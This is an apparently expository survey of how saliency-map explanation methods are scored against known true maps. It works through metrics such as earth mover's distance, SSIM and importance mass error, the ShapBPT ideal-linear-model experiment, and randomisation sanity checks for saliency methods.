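Setting negative values to zero makes the gradient perfect, because only pixel 4 was out of proportion. Shifting makes RISE perfect, because it removes the offset. Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the same ranking as histogram intersection in all three rows.

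Taking absolute values hides errors of sign. With a baseline of 1.5, integrated gradients returned (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5), which wrongly shows pixel 4 raising the output. After taking absolute values and normalising, this map and the gradient map are both (0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.25), so every metric gives them the same score. A tester who needs a distribution metric can catch these errors by comparing the positive and negative parts separately. For the four-pixel image, this would also show that the RISE map has no negative part.

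The signs of saliency scores cause trouble even in tests without a true map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) altered the pixels of small photographs in the order given by several saliency methods. Gradient times input and a version of SHAP, both of which produce negative scores, did well when the highest-scoring pixels came first. They did worse than a random order when the lowest-scoring pixels came first, because those pixels had the most negative scores, not the scores closest to zero.

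### Distance across the image

Suppose all the true weight is on the first pixel of a row of four. One map puts all its weight on the second pixel and another puts it on the fourth. Neither overlaps with the true map, and every metric defined so far gives both the same result.

Earth mover's distance separates them. It treats the weights as piles of earth and calculates the least work needed to turn one map into the other:

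$$\mathrm{EMD}=\min_{F}\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}D_{ij},\qquad \sum_jF_{ij}=\hat\phi_i,\quad \sum_iF_{ij}=\hat a_j,\quad F_{ij}\ge 0.$$

Here $F_{ij}$ is the weight moved from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, and $D_{ij}$ is the distance between them. In the example, the results are 1 and 3 pixels. The metric penalises distant errors more than near ones. However, it does not account for the original scale of the maps, and it has the same trouble with negative values as other distribution metrics.

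Spatial tolerance can give a map that misses every important point a better score than one that marks a correct point. If three equally important points lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of 30 pixels, a map with all its weight in the empty centre has an earth mover's distance of about 17 pixels, while a map with all its weight on one corner has a distance of 20. Bylinskii and colleagues found the same tendency to favour a position between several true locations. The distance is also slow to compute because the calculation considers moves between every pair of pixels, about 2.5 billion pairs for an image of 224 × 224 pixels.

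Structural similarity, or SSIM, is a measure of image quality that compares small windows of two images and averages the results. For one window, its usual formula is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_\phi\mu_a+C_1)(2\sigma_{\phi a}+C_2)}{(\mu_\phi^2+\mu_a^2+C_1)(\sigma_\phi^2+\sigma_a^2+C_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma^2$ a variance, $\sigma_{\phi a}$ the covariance, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants. It penalises differences in local brightness, contrast and pattern. Unlike earth mover's distance, it does not measure how far a misplaced feature has moved. If the four-pixel image is a single window and both constants are zero, SSIM is 0.59 for the gradient and 0.55 for RISE. The mean of the gradient map is 2.5 times too small and that of the RISE map 2.5 times too large, which costs them equally. RISE falls behind because it halves the contrast.

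SSIM is a poor measure for sparse maps. In the disc image, about 98% of 11 × 11 pixel windows are entirely black, so a map of zeros matches them perfectly and gets an average SSIM of about 0.98 even though it doesn't show the disc. Positive and negative contributions can also cancel out in a window, and a tiny difference in the mean then has a large effect on SSIM.

### True maps that only mark pixels

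Some tests provide only a set $R$ of relevant pixels, without specifying how much each one contributes. A saliency map still contains scores, so the tester either selects the highest-scoring pixels to compare with $R$ or measures how much of the total score lies in $R$.

Let $T$ be the set of selected pixels. Precision is the share of them that are relevant, while intersection over union also counts relevant pixels that the selection missed:

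$$\mathrm{Precision}=\frac{|T\cap R|}{|T|},\qquad \mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|T\cap R|}{|T\cup R|}.$$

Precision and intersection over union both ignore the order and amounts of the scores within the selection, and both depend on how many pixels are selected. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) selects the pixels with the highest absolute scores, as many as there are in $R$. In the four-pixel image, pixels 1, 2 and 4 have nonzero contributions. The same three pixels score highest in the gradient map. The top three in the RISE map include pixel 3 instead of pixel 4, which gives a precision of 0.67 and an intersection over union of 0.5.

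Importance mass error needs no selection. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, define it as the share of the total absolute score that lies outside the relevant set:

$$\mathrm{IME}=1-\frac{\sum_{i\in R}|\phi_i|}{\sum_i|\phi_i|}.$$

The metric is 0 for the gradient map and 0.2 for RISE, which gives pixel 3 a score of 2.5 out of a total of 12.5. It penalises scores on irrelevant pixels but not omissions, so a map that marks only pixel 1 also gets a perfect 0. Gjølbye and colleagues accept this because a trained network may use only some of the pixels that could help it. With a summation model, the tester knows which pixels the model uses and has no reason to accept a map that leaves some out.

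Scores with the same name can also run in opposite directions. Clark and colleagues divide the earth mover's distance by the longest distance in the image and subtract the result from 1, so higher is better. Gjølbye and colleagues leave out the subtraction, so lower is better.

### Comparison with uninformative maps

A score means little unless it is compared with the scores of maps that use no information about the model. In the four-pixel example, a map of zeros has a mean absolute error of 1.75, which is better than the 1.875 of RISE. The image itself, (2, 2, 1, 1), has an error of 1.25. Its Pearson correlation with the true map is 0.91, the same as for RISE with two-pixel cells, because that RISE map, (5.5, 5.5, 2, 2), is a rescaled and shifted copy of the image.

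A perfect Spearman correlation is also weak evidence on four pixels. A random order would achieve it once in 24 attempts.

Clark and colleagues trained networks to recognise T-shaped and L-shaped figures on noisy backgrounds, and compared 16 saliency methods with four maps that ignore the model: random values, the image itself and two edge detectors. With smooth background noise, one edge detector beat nearly all of the methods on two of the four tasks. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute such results to the sharp edges of the figures, and the edge detector's advantage disappeared on brain scans with artificial lesions. On a summation model, the true map is the image multiplied by the weights, so it can also contain the image's edges. The image and an edge detector are therefore useful comparisons for summation models too.

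A uniform map is another reference for comparison. The two figures together cover about one-eighth of the image, so if both count as relevant, a uniform map has an importance mass error of about 0.88. A method with an error of 0.8 would do better than the uniform map but would still put most of its score in the wrong place.

Kullback–Leibler divergence is especially hard to interpret without a reference value, because it has no upper limit. In *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) applied LIME directly to a weighted sum of the numbers of circles, squares and crosses in an image. They used the result with the fewest LIME samples, a divergence of 3.89, as their reference. With 128 samples, the divergence fell to 1.25 and earth mover's distance fell from 0.87 to 0.05. They also tested a function that returned only whether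 a weighted difference of two counts was at least zero. LIME's maps were closer to the truth for this function than for the sum by earth mover's distance (0.039 against 0.047), but further from it by Kullback–Leibler divergence (2.34 against 1.25).

### Evidence from predictions of human gaze

The most detailed comparisons of these metrics come from a different field, where a "saliency map" predicts where people will look in a photograph. The reference in that field is a blurred map of recorded eye movements.

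Bylinskii and colleagues studied eight metrics on 300 photographs, each viewed by 39 people. The table gives the average scores of four simple predictions. Higher scores are better for the first two metrics, and lower scores for the other two.

| Prediction | Histogram intersection | Pearson correlation | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze of one other person | 0.38 | 0.53 | 6.19 | 3.48 |
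| Centre of the image | 0.45 | 0.38 | 1.24 | 3.72 |
| Gaze map of another photograph | 0.34 | 0.20 | 6.12 | 4.59 |
| Uniform map | 0.33 | 0.00 | 2.09 | 6.35 |

One person's gaze is the best prediction by Pearson correlation and earth mover's distance. It is the worst by Kullback–Leibler divergence because one person looks at only a few places, which leaves many zeros where others looked.

In another experiment, Bylinskii and colleagues took the true gaze map and set a random quarter of its above-average pixels to zero. They expressed how much the score worsened as a percentage of the difference between a perfect score and that of a uniform map. It was 2% for earth mover's distance, 15% for Pearson correlation, 33% for histogram intersection and 122% for Kullback–Leibler divergence, so by the last metric the damaged map was worse than a uniform one.

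When Bylinskii and colleagues used different metrics to rank the prediction models in a public benchmark, five of them, including Pearson correlation, histogram intersection and earth mover's distance, gave similar orders, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.98. Metrics agreed much more on models tuned for blur, scale and people's tendency to look at the centre, so much of the disagreement came from these general properties of the maps.

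Kümmerer and colleagues showed that saliency metrics still conflict somewhat even when the true probability of looking at each point is known. They simulated 1,000 sets of 100 eye fixations from an invented distribution and made a separate map for each metric or pair of metrics. Each map scored best on the metric or pair they had designed it for, and no single map was best on all seven metrics.

This conflict arises because the recorded fixations are a random sample, and each metric gives its best score to a different way of predicting that sample. A summation model, by contrast, has an exact true map, which gets the best possible score on every metric that accepts both positive and negative values. The conflict therefore remains only for imperfect maps, as the four-pixel example shows.

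Other differences limit the comparison. Gaze maps have no negative values and their total is arbitrary, whereas contributions have signs and add up to the model's output. Blurring a gaze map allows for eye-tracking errors, but a tester knows the exact position of every contribution. Each formula's sensitivity to zeros, blur and distance does carry over to contributions.

These sensitivities also affect how saliency methods rank. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, compared 13 methods on networks trained to reproduce a known rule. On images with a striped background, guided backpropagation ranked first and Grad-CAM sixth by earth mover's distance, but by histogram intersection Grad-CAM ranked second and guided backpropagation seventh. They attribute this to histogram intersection penalising faint noise, which earth mover's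 distance mostly ignores. This is only partly convincing, because faint noise far from the relevant area adds a lot to earth mover's distance if both maps have the same total weight. Their formula also penalises unequal totals, so the scaling of the maps may have contributed to the reversal.

### Matching the metric to the claim

The right metric depends on what the saliency map is supposed to show. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide an amount of output among the inputs, so the size of each value matters. Mean absolute error measures errors in size in the units of the output, provided that the tester does not rescale the maps and uses the same baseline for both. Mean squared error is better if one large mistake would do more harm than many small ones. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation compare only relative sizes, and Pearson correlation also ignores any constant added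 to every value in a map.

Mean absolute error is an unfair test of RISE, which is not meant to estimate the exact amount each pixel contributes. Spearman correlation tests whether RISE ranks the pixels correctly. If users will look only at the brightest part of the map, precision among the highest-scoring pixels is more relevant than the order of all the pixels.

To assess a claim about where the important pixels are, earth mover's distance measures how far the map's weight is from where it should be, and importance mass error measures how much of the weight lies on irrelevant pixels. Neither metric, nor even a perfect rank correlation, can support a statement such as "pixel 1 accounts for 4 of the 5 points of output".

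## An ideal linear model on photographs: the ShapBPT experiment of 2026

The summation experiment of 2021 used one artificial image and reported no distances. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, ran a similar test on 574 photographs and scored the maps. Their paper introduces a saliency method, ShapBPT, which they first tested on the image classifier ResNet50. Because an object's outline is not a reliable true map for a trained classifier, they then replaced ResNet50 with a formula and repeated the experiment:

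$$\nu(S)=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|G|}.$$

Here $G$ is the set of pixels that a mask supplied with the photograph marks as the object, and $S$ is the set of visible pixels. If half of the object's pixels are visible, the output is 0.5, regardless of the background.

Rashid and colleagues call this an ideal linear model. It is a summation model, as becomes clear if $z_i$ is 1 when pixel $i$ is visible and 0 when it is hidden:

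$$\nu=\sum_{i\in G}\frac{1}{|G|}\,z_i.$$

Each object pixel has a weight of $1/|G|$ and every other pixel has a weight of 0. In the complete photograph every $z_i$ is 1, so each pixel's contribution equals its weight. If the object has 10,000 pixels, each contributes 0.0001, and the contributions sum to the full output of 1.

The model's inputs record whether each pixel is visible, not how bright it is. A hidden pixel adds nothing to the output, so the tester doesn't have to choose a fill colour or risk using the wrong baseline. The photograph's colours don't affect the output, but ShapBPT uses them to choose its regions.

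### Shapley values over a hierarchy of regions

Exact Shapley values would reproduce the true map of this model but cannot feasibly be computed for a photograph. ShapBPT instead uses the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups, which here are image regions. ShapBPT splits the image into two regions, then splits each of those in two, and so on down to single pixels. When it measures the effect of one region, it shows or hides regions in other branches of this tree only as whole blocks.

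For a pixel $i$ in a region $T$, with the pixels in $Q$ already visible, the score is

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1) & \text{if } T \text{ splits into } T_1 \text{ and } T_2,\\[4pt] \dfrac{\nu(Q\cup T)-\nu(Q)}{|T|} & \text{if the splitting stops at } T,\end{cases}$$

where $T_1$ is the part that contains pixel $i$. The upper line averages the scores that the pixel gets with and without the neighbouring part $T_2$. The lower line takes the change in output when the whole region appears and divides it equally among the region's pixels.

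Each split needs two model calls and creates four new cases, because the method has to measure each part with and without the other. One complete level of splits takes 2 calls, two levels take 10, three take 42, four take 170 and five take 682. A budget of 1,000 calls therefore allows only five complete levels, or 32 regions. To use the budget better, the method splits regions unevenly and continues where the output changes most.

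SHAP's Partition Explainer, a widely used tool, halves each rectangle across its longer side. Rashid and colleagues call the resulting regions axis-aligned, or AA. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, 32 equal AA regions would each measure 28 × 56 pixels, whatever the photograph showed.

ShapBPT builds its regions from the photograph, using a binary partition tree, or BPT. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions $T_i$ and $T_j$ with the smallest value of

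$$\mathrm{dist}(T_i,T_j)=\mathrm{clr}^2\cdot\mathrm{area}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{perimeter}}.$$

All three quantities describe the merged region, and $\mathrm{clr}^2$ is the sum of its squared colour ranges. Regions of similar colour therefore merge early, while the area term keeps the tree balanced. The explanation makes its first cut by undoing the last merge.

Rashid and colleagues describe ShapBPT's refinement procedure as conceptually equivalent to SHAP's existing one, and the ShapBPT source code (*shap_bpt.shap_bpt*) applies the same routine to both kinds of tree. Comparing AA and BPT at the same budget is therefore mainly a way to compare region shapes.

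### A region that crosses the object's edge

On the ideal linear model, revealing region $T$ changes the output by $|T\cap G|/|G|$, regardless of which other pixels are visible. If the splitting stops there, each pixel in the region gets the score

$$\phi_i=\frac{|T\cap G|}{|T|\,|G|},$$

which is the average of the true map over that region. The scores are exact for a region that lies entirely inside or outside the object, but a region that crosses the edge gives part of the object's contribution to the background.

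For example, if the first three pixels in a row of eight form the object, each of the three contributes ⅓. The first axis-aligned cut falls between pixels 4 and 5, so pixel 4 shares a region with the entire object. The region's total score of 1 is spread evenly over its four pixels, so pixel 4 gets ¼ although it contributes nothing.

| Regions | Map | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| True map | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
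| AA: 1–4, 5–8 | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.063 |
| AA: 1–2, 3–4, 5–8 | (⅓, ⅓, ⅙, ⅙, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.042 |
| BPT, object in its own colour: 1–3, 4–8 | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| BPT, pixel 3 in the background colour: 1–2, 3–8 | (⅓, ⅓, 1/18, 1/18, 1/18, 1/18, 1/18, 1/18) | 0.069 |

If the object is one colour and the background another, merges within each colour have a distance of zero, so they happen first. The top cut of the tree then follows the object's edge, and BPT finds the exact map with two model calls.

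AA needs 22 calls if it always proceeds with the case that has the largest change in output, weighted by that case's share in the average. Eight of those calls separate pixel 1 from pixel 2, which changes nothing because both lie inside the object. The splitting rule selects regions by the size of their effect, regardless of whether they mix object and background.

The last row shows how much BPT depends on colour. If pixel 3 belongs to the object but matches the background in colour, the first BPT cut puts it in the wrong region. After one cut, the BPT map then has a larger error than the AA map.

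### The comparison on 574 photographs

The photographs came from ImageNet-S50, a dataset that provides detailed object masks. Rashid and colleagues kept only the photographs whose mask showed the class ResNet50 ranked first, and used the same 574 images for the ideal linear model.

The experiment tested BPT, AA and LIME with budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 model calls. LIME used fixed regions from a separate segmentation program, one region for every five calls. With ResNet50, the comparison also included Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation and three gradient-based methods, for 14 entries in total. Grad-CAM and related methods could not run on the ideal linear model because it is a plain sum. The table of significance tests lists 12 entries for this model, but a figure shows only nine, which matches BPT, AA and LIME at three budgets each.

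Two of the four metrics were the areas under the output curves of the insertion test (higher is better) and the deletion test (lower is better). The other two used the intersection over union between the object and the highest-scoring pixels. Over all possible numbers of selected pixels, one took the maximum value and the other took the average.

All four metrics depend only on the order of the pixels, so none measures whether an object pixel gets a score of $1/|G|$. The experiment therefore used the locations of the known contributions but not their exact values.

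The insertion and deletion results also duplicate each other on this model. Any set of pixels and its complement together contain the whole object, so their outputs add up to 1:

$$\nu(S)+\nu(\mathcal N\setminus S)=1,$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the set of all pixels. The insertion and deletion areas therefore also add up to 1, and a method that does better on one must do better on the other. The experiment has three distinct measurements, not four.

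A perfect map always scores 1 on maximum intersection over union, but its scores on the other three metrics depend on the object's size. If the object covers a share $g$ of the image, the best possible insertion area is $1-g/2$, and the best average intersection over union is $g/2-g\ln g$. These are 0.95 and 0.28 for an object that covers a tenth of the image, and 0.75 and 0.60 for one that covers half. An average intersection over union of 0.28 is therefore perfect for the smaller object but poor for the larger one.

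BPT scored better than AA on all four metrics at every budget. The paper presents the scores only as box plots, so the exact size of the lead would have to be calculated from the notebooks and precomputed files in ShapBPT's *Experiments repository*. The significance tests reject the hypothesis that all the methods have the same average score, but they do not establish that BPT and AA differ from each other.

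Rashid and colleagues also repeated the linear experiment with budgets from 100 to 2,000 calls, in steps of 100. AA needed a much larger budget than BPT to reach similar scores. This fits the worked example, in which AA finds the exact map but only after many more calls.

### The same photographs with ResNet50

The experiment with the real classifier replaced hidden pixels with uniform grey. BPT again ranked at or near the top on every metric, but it no longer beat AA in every comparison.

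| Comparison | ResNet50 | Ideal linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion area | AA slightly better than BPT | BPT better than AA at every budget |
| Deletion area | BPT better than AA | BPT better than AA at every budget |
| Both measures of intersection over union | BPT better than AA | BPT better than AA at every budget |
| Grad-CAM on intersection over union | Similar to BPT | Not tested |

ResNet50 cannot have simply added up contributions from visible pixels, because AA did better on insertion but worse on deletion. For any additive model whose output runs from 0 to 1, whichever pixels it uses, the insertion and deletion areas add up to 1, so a method that does better on one also does better on the other. The mixed result therefore can't be explained only by the network relying on pixels outside the mask. The effect of a pixel must have depended on what else was visible, or on the grey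 shapes that the masking created.

The reversal was not a general feature of trained networks. With SwinViT, a network of the transformer type, BPT led on all the metrics.

Grad-CAM's absence from the ideal linear model experiment is the more important gap. It was the only method that matched BPT's intersection over union on ResNet50, although Rashid and colleagues considered its maps blurrier. BPT therefore ranked first on the ideal linear model against a weaker set of methods.

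### How the object masks favour ShapBPT

Rashid and colleagues call the linear experiment "fully unbiased" because the model is linear. Linearity removes one source of bias, since there is no doubt about which pixels the model uses, but it does not make the test neutral between methods. The true map is the outline of an object in the photograph, and BPT searches for regions bounded by changes of colour, which often follow such outlines. BPT therefore gets information about the true map from the photograph before it makes any model calls, while AA does not.

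The true map also suits the method because every object pixel contributes the same amount, and the method gives every pixel in an undivided region the same score. If a network recognised a dog mainly by its eyes, the true map would be much less even, and a region that matched the dog's outline perfectly would still have the wrong scores until the method split it further.

Rashid and colleagues tested BPT's distance formula by removing one term at a time and explaining ResNet50's predictions for 100 photographs, with 100 calls each. Without the colour term, the maximum intersection over union fell by 24.4% and the average by 12.6%. Without the perimeter term, they fell by only 3.8% and 2.7%. These results support their choice of formula, but also suggest that much of the agreement with the masks comes from the colours of the photograph.

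Their user study has a similar limitation, because the students' preferences measure plausibility. Twenty graduate students ranked four maps for each of four photographs. They preferred BPT for its clear, crisp maps, putting it first in 51% of the 80 rankings and Grad-CAM first in 33%. In a direct comparison, the difference between the two was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.079).

Rashid and colleagues concede that the ideal model is "less realistic than a deep learning model", but argue that it provides a simpler setting with minimal noise and a better basis for assessment. This trade-off is reasonable for measuring how quickly the method finds an object whose pixels all count equally. They also state on a poster about the method that the result "strongly depends" on the chosen hierarchy of regions, which is a reason to vary the true map as well as the hierarchy.

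The formula would make this easy, because $G$ can be any set of pixels. A tester could pair each photograph with another photograph's mask, so that the contributions no longer followed the visible edges. BPT would then have no obvious advantage over AA. If $G$ were a rectangle that matched the axis-aligned cuts, AA could find the exact map in a few steps, while BPT might have to split many irregular regions. Comparing these versions with the original would show how much of BPT's lead depends on contributions that follow an object's outline.

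## A sum placed after a convolution: the simple models in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps"

A weighted sum treats each pixel separately, but image classifiers usually begin by comparing neighbouring pixels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues worked out the saliency maps for a linear model and for a one-layer convolutional network, which does compare neighbouring pixels and whose outputs are summed. They wanted to explain why some saliency maps of trained networks looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using any trained model.

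The linear model in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" is a weighted sum, so its gradient is the weights. With random weights, the gradient map is therefore white noise, while integrated gradients, which multiplies the weights by the input, returns a noisy copy of the image. (The published derivation has an extra factor of $\alpha$ in the integral, which halves the integrated gradients scores. With a zero baseline, the halved scores would add up to only half the output.) Because the gradient map of a linear model contains no trace of the image, this model can't explain the edges in the gradient maps of networks.

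### The gradient of the convolutional model

A convolution slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the image and calculates a weighted sum of the pixels in each window. A rectifier, or ReLU, sets the negative results to zero, and the model adds up the rest. For a single row of pixels,

$$f(x)=\sum_i \max(0,\,z_i),\qquad z_i=\sum_k w_k\,x_{i+k}.$$

Adebayo and colleagues used a 3 × 3 filter on a greyscale image, but the principle is the same. Let $a_i$ be 1 if window $i$ is active, meaning that $z_i$ is positive, and 0 otherwise. The gradient is

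$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=\sum_k a_{i-k}\,w_k.$$

A pixel's gradient is the sum of the weights applied to it by the active windows that contain it. In an evenly bright area, the windows are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same gradient, which is the sum of the filter weights if the windows are active and zero if they are not. Away from the image's border, the gradient changes only where the pattern of active windows changes, which is often at an edge.

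For example, suppose the input is (0, 0, 3, 3, 0, 0), a bright bar on a black background, and the filter is (−1, 1), which subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. The filter's outputs over the five windows are (0, 3, 0, −3, 0). The rectifier sets the −3 to 0, so the outputs sum to 3. Only the second window, which covers pixels 2 and 3, is active, so the gradient map is (0, −1, 1, 0, 0, 0).

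Three of the windows give exactly zero, where the rectifier has no unique slope. TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX all use a slope of 0 there, according to *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin et al., 2021). An early paper on gradient maps, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), uses the same rule. The formula in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* uses a slope of 1 instead, which would change the map to (−1, 0, 0, 1, −1, 1).

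Depending on this convention, gradient times input assigns the full score of 3 to either pixel 3 or pixel 4, and both maps pass a completeness check. Black backgrounds produce exact zeros with any filter, so a tester who uses them should state the convention. SmoothGrad avoids the problem because a little noise makes each zero window active about half the time. Its expected map is the average of the two gradient maps, (−½, −½, ½, ½, −½, ½).

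### Artefact or true report

The edge in the first gradient map accurately reflects what the model computes. With the filter (−1, 1), the model adds up every rise in brightness from left to right. Making the bar wider or brightening the whole image by 1 leaves the output at 3, so the model responds to edges and not to brightness itself.

Other filters produce different results for the same bar. The table uses the slightly brighter image (1, 1, 4, 4, 1, 1) so that the filter output for background windows is not always zero. Pixels 1 and 6 each lie in only one window, so their gradients partly reflect the image border.

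| Filter | What the model adds up | Output | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | Rises in brightness | 3 | (0, −1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | Falls in brightness | 3 | (0, 0, 0, 1, −1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | Brightness | 22 | (1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1) |
| (−1, 2) | Mostly brightness, but a window switches off if brightness falls by half or more | 13 | (−1, 1, 1, 2, −1, 2) |

An edge detector would mark both ends of the bar in all four cases. The gradient marks the left end for the first filter, the right end for the second and neither end for the third. With the third filter, every window is active and the model is a pure sum. If a saliency method outlined the bar for this filter, the outline would be an artefact.

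The right-hand edge stands out in the last filter's gradient map, and the gradients there are correct, but the model also responds to pixels 2 and 3, at the same rate as it would in an evenly bright area. Someone who concluded from the map that the model uses only the edge would be misreading it, and could find the mistake only by checking the filter.

Looking at the map cannot show whether it reflects the model. Edges naturally catch people's attention, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, so a map full of edges tends to look right either way. It may well be right for a trained network, since the first-layer filters of trained networks often come to resemble edge detectors, whatever the task (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). But *How Do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?* (2023) describes a network that does use pixels far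 from edges. Guided backpropagation tends to emphasise edges regardless of their importance, so the researchers modified it to measure the effect of patterns across small patches instead of single pixels.

The convolutional model cannot expose this fault in guided backpropagation. The method differs from the plain gradient only when a negative signal passes backwards through a rectifier. Here the sum sends a signal of +1 back to every rectifier, so the two methods give identical maps. A proxy model would need some negative weights after the rectifier to distinguish them.

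Knowing the filter also doesn't determine a single list of contributions, as knowing the weights would for a weighted sum. On the original input, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives pixel 3 all 3 points, while Shapley values give 1.5 each to pixels 3 and 4. Single-pixel occlusion gives zero everywhere, because removing either bright pixel leaves a narrower bar that still produces an output of 3. A tester can use the model to check each calculation, but must decide what "contribution" means before choosing one of these maps as the true map.

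### Dependence on the model is not correctness

The main experiments in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tested whether a map depends on the model at all, not whether it matches known contributions. In the parameter randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once, cumulatively from the output layer down, or in only one layer at a time. In the data randomisation test, they trained the same type of network on shuffled labels. A method fails either test if its maps stay much the same.

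On the image classifier Inception v3, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, while those from guided backpropagation did not. With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero when the signs were kept. The SmoothGrad map also changed a great deal. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it as turning into a noisy edge detector, which fits the convolutional model better than the linear one.

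A correct map can fail such a test. Suppose that the small convolutional model multiplies each rectified output by its own weight $v_i$ before adding them up. For the black-background bar, only the second window is active, so the gradient map is

$$v_2\times(0,\,-1,\,1,\,0,\,0,\,0).$$

Randomising $v$ can change the map's scale and sign but not its shape, so taking absolute values and rescaling makes the maps from before and after randomisation identical. Both maps are correct, because the model does not respond to a window whose convolution output the rectifier sets to zero, whatever the value of $v$.

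Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make this argument for deep networks in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomized the weights of the layers above. Layer-wise relevance propagation gave low scores to uniform surfaces, such as a lake or grass, before and after the randomization. They also found low scores for these surfaces when they explained only the sum of the activations at layer 12, which is in effect a much larger version of the 2018 model. Random weights in the upper layers cannot make features relevant if the lower layers ignore them.

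Strong activations also tend to stay important. If every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in a second group of equal size, then with random weights there is at most about a 3% chance that the first group's total is positive and the second group's total is at least as large. This figure follows from a theorem Binder and colleagues prove for a single unit, so it is only a rough guide to a whole network.

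Binder and colleagues also show that noise does well on the randomisation test. Structural similarity between two maps is close to zero when their pixels vary independently, so a method that returned random scores would score very well. This may partly explain why noisy gradient maps pass. When they replaced the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies, guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the classifier much better than the gradient did, the reverse of their ranking under randomisation. They acknowledge that occlusion has its own problems, but the conflict is a good reason to use randomisation as a pass-or-fail check and not to rank methods.

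#### Signs, black pixels and the choice of task

The first reply came before the main paper and responded to an earlier workshop paper. In that workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had reported that integrated gradients maps of handwritten digits hardly changed when the weights were random. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, attributed this to the analysis ignoring the signs of the scores and including black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical digit image. With a black baseline, these pixels score zero for any network, and the shared zeros push the rank correlation between maps towards 1.

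Without the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, roughly the correlation between two copies of a digit after they are multiplied by unrelated random numbers. When signs were included, it fell to zero even with the black pixels. The main paper then reported correlations both with and without signs, which is why its result for integrated gradients was mixed.

The persistent outline comes from multiplying by the input. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed this multiplication from integrated gradients. On an image classifier, removing it almost halved the structural similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. On a text classifier, randomisation changed the maps substantially with or without the multiplication. They recommend comparing both versions to see how much of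 a map comes from the input.

That comparison is useful, but multiplying by the input is not necessarily a fault. On a weighted sum, gradient times input matches the true map because of that multiplication. The correct map could still look suspicious in a randomisation test, because the digit would remain visible under any weights.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* removes the outline in another way. Its method calculates a gradient-times-input map for every label and keeps a pixel's score only if the chosen label has the highest positive or lowest negative score there. In a randomised network, no label has a consistent advantage, so the map becomes almost blank and the method passes. This shows that the method reacts to randomisation, but not that it keeps the right pixels on the trained network.

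The choice of task can also decide the result. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that when a photograph contains one central object, even a random network may respond mainly to that object, so similar maps from random and trained networks don't necessarily mean that the method ignores the weights. They combined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, into single images and trained a network to name only the object from a specified group of classes. Guided backpropagation marked both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the sanity check, and its map for the trained network matched the region the task required.

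The evidence consists of example maps, not distances, and the network's accuracy was only about 77%. Even so, the experiment weakens the case for rejecting guided backpropagation entirely. It doesn't show that the method gives the correct amounts, because the task determines which photograph matters but not how much each pixel contributes.

Researchers still use the randomisation test, with some of these criticisms in mind. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out structural similarity because of work by Binder and colleagues, while *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as a complementary diagnostic. SplitLRP, one of the latter paper's methods, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 after the last three layers of VGG-16 were given random weights. A correct map could do the same on the small convolutional model, so this figure alone can't show whether SplitLRP is wrong.

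*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) applies the test to SEAMS, a method it introduces. SEAMS maps can resemble the output of an edge detector, which is the problem that prompted the 2018 analysis. On 100 photographs, the maps of the trained and fully randomised networks had an average Pearson correlation of 0.28, and the regions they selected had an average intersection over union of 0.04. An edge detector would have scored 1 on both, so SEAMS depends on the weights. A tester could run SEAMS on the four small filters above to find out whether the edges it marks are the ones a model uses.

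## Additive models with curved and interacting terms

In a weighted sum, each input has one known contribution, while the small convolutional model allows several defensible lists of contributions. Additive models lie between the two. Their output is a sum of functions, and each function takes only some of the inputs:

$$F(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j\big(x_{D_j}\big).$$

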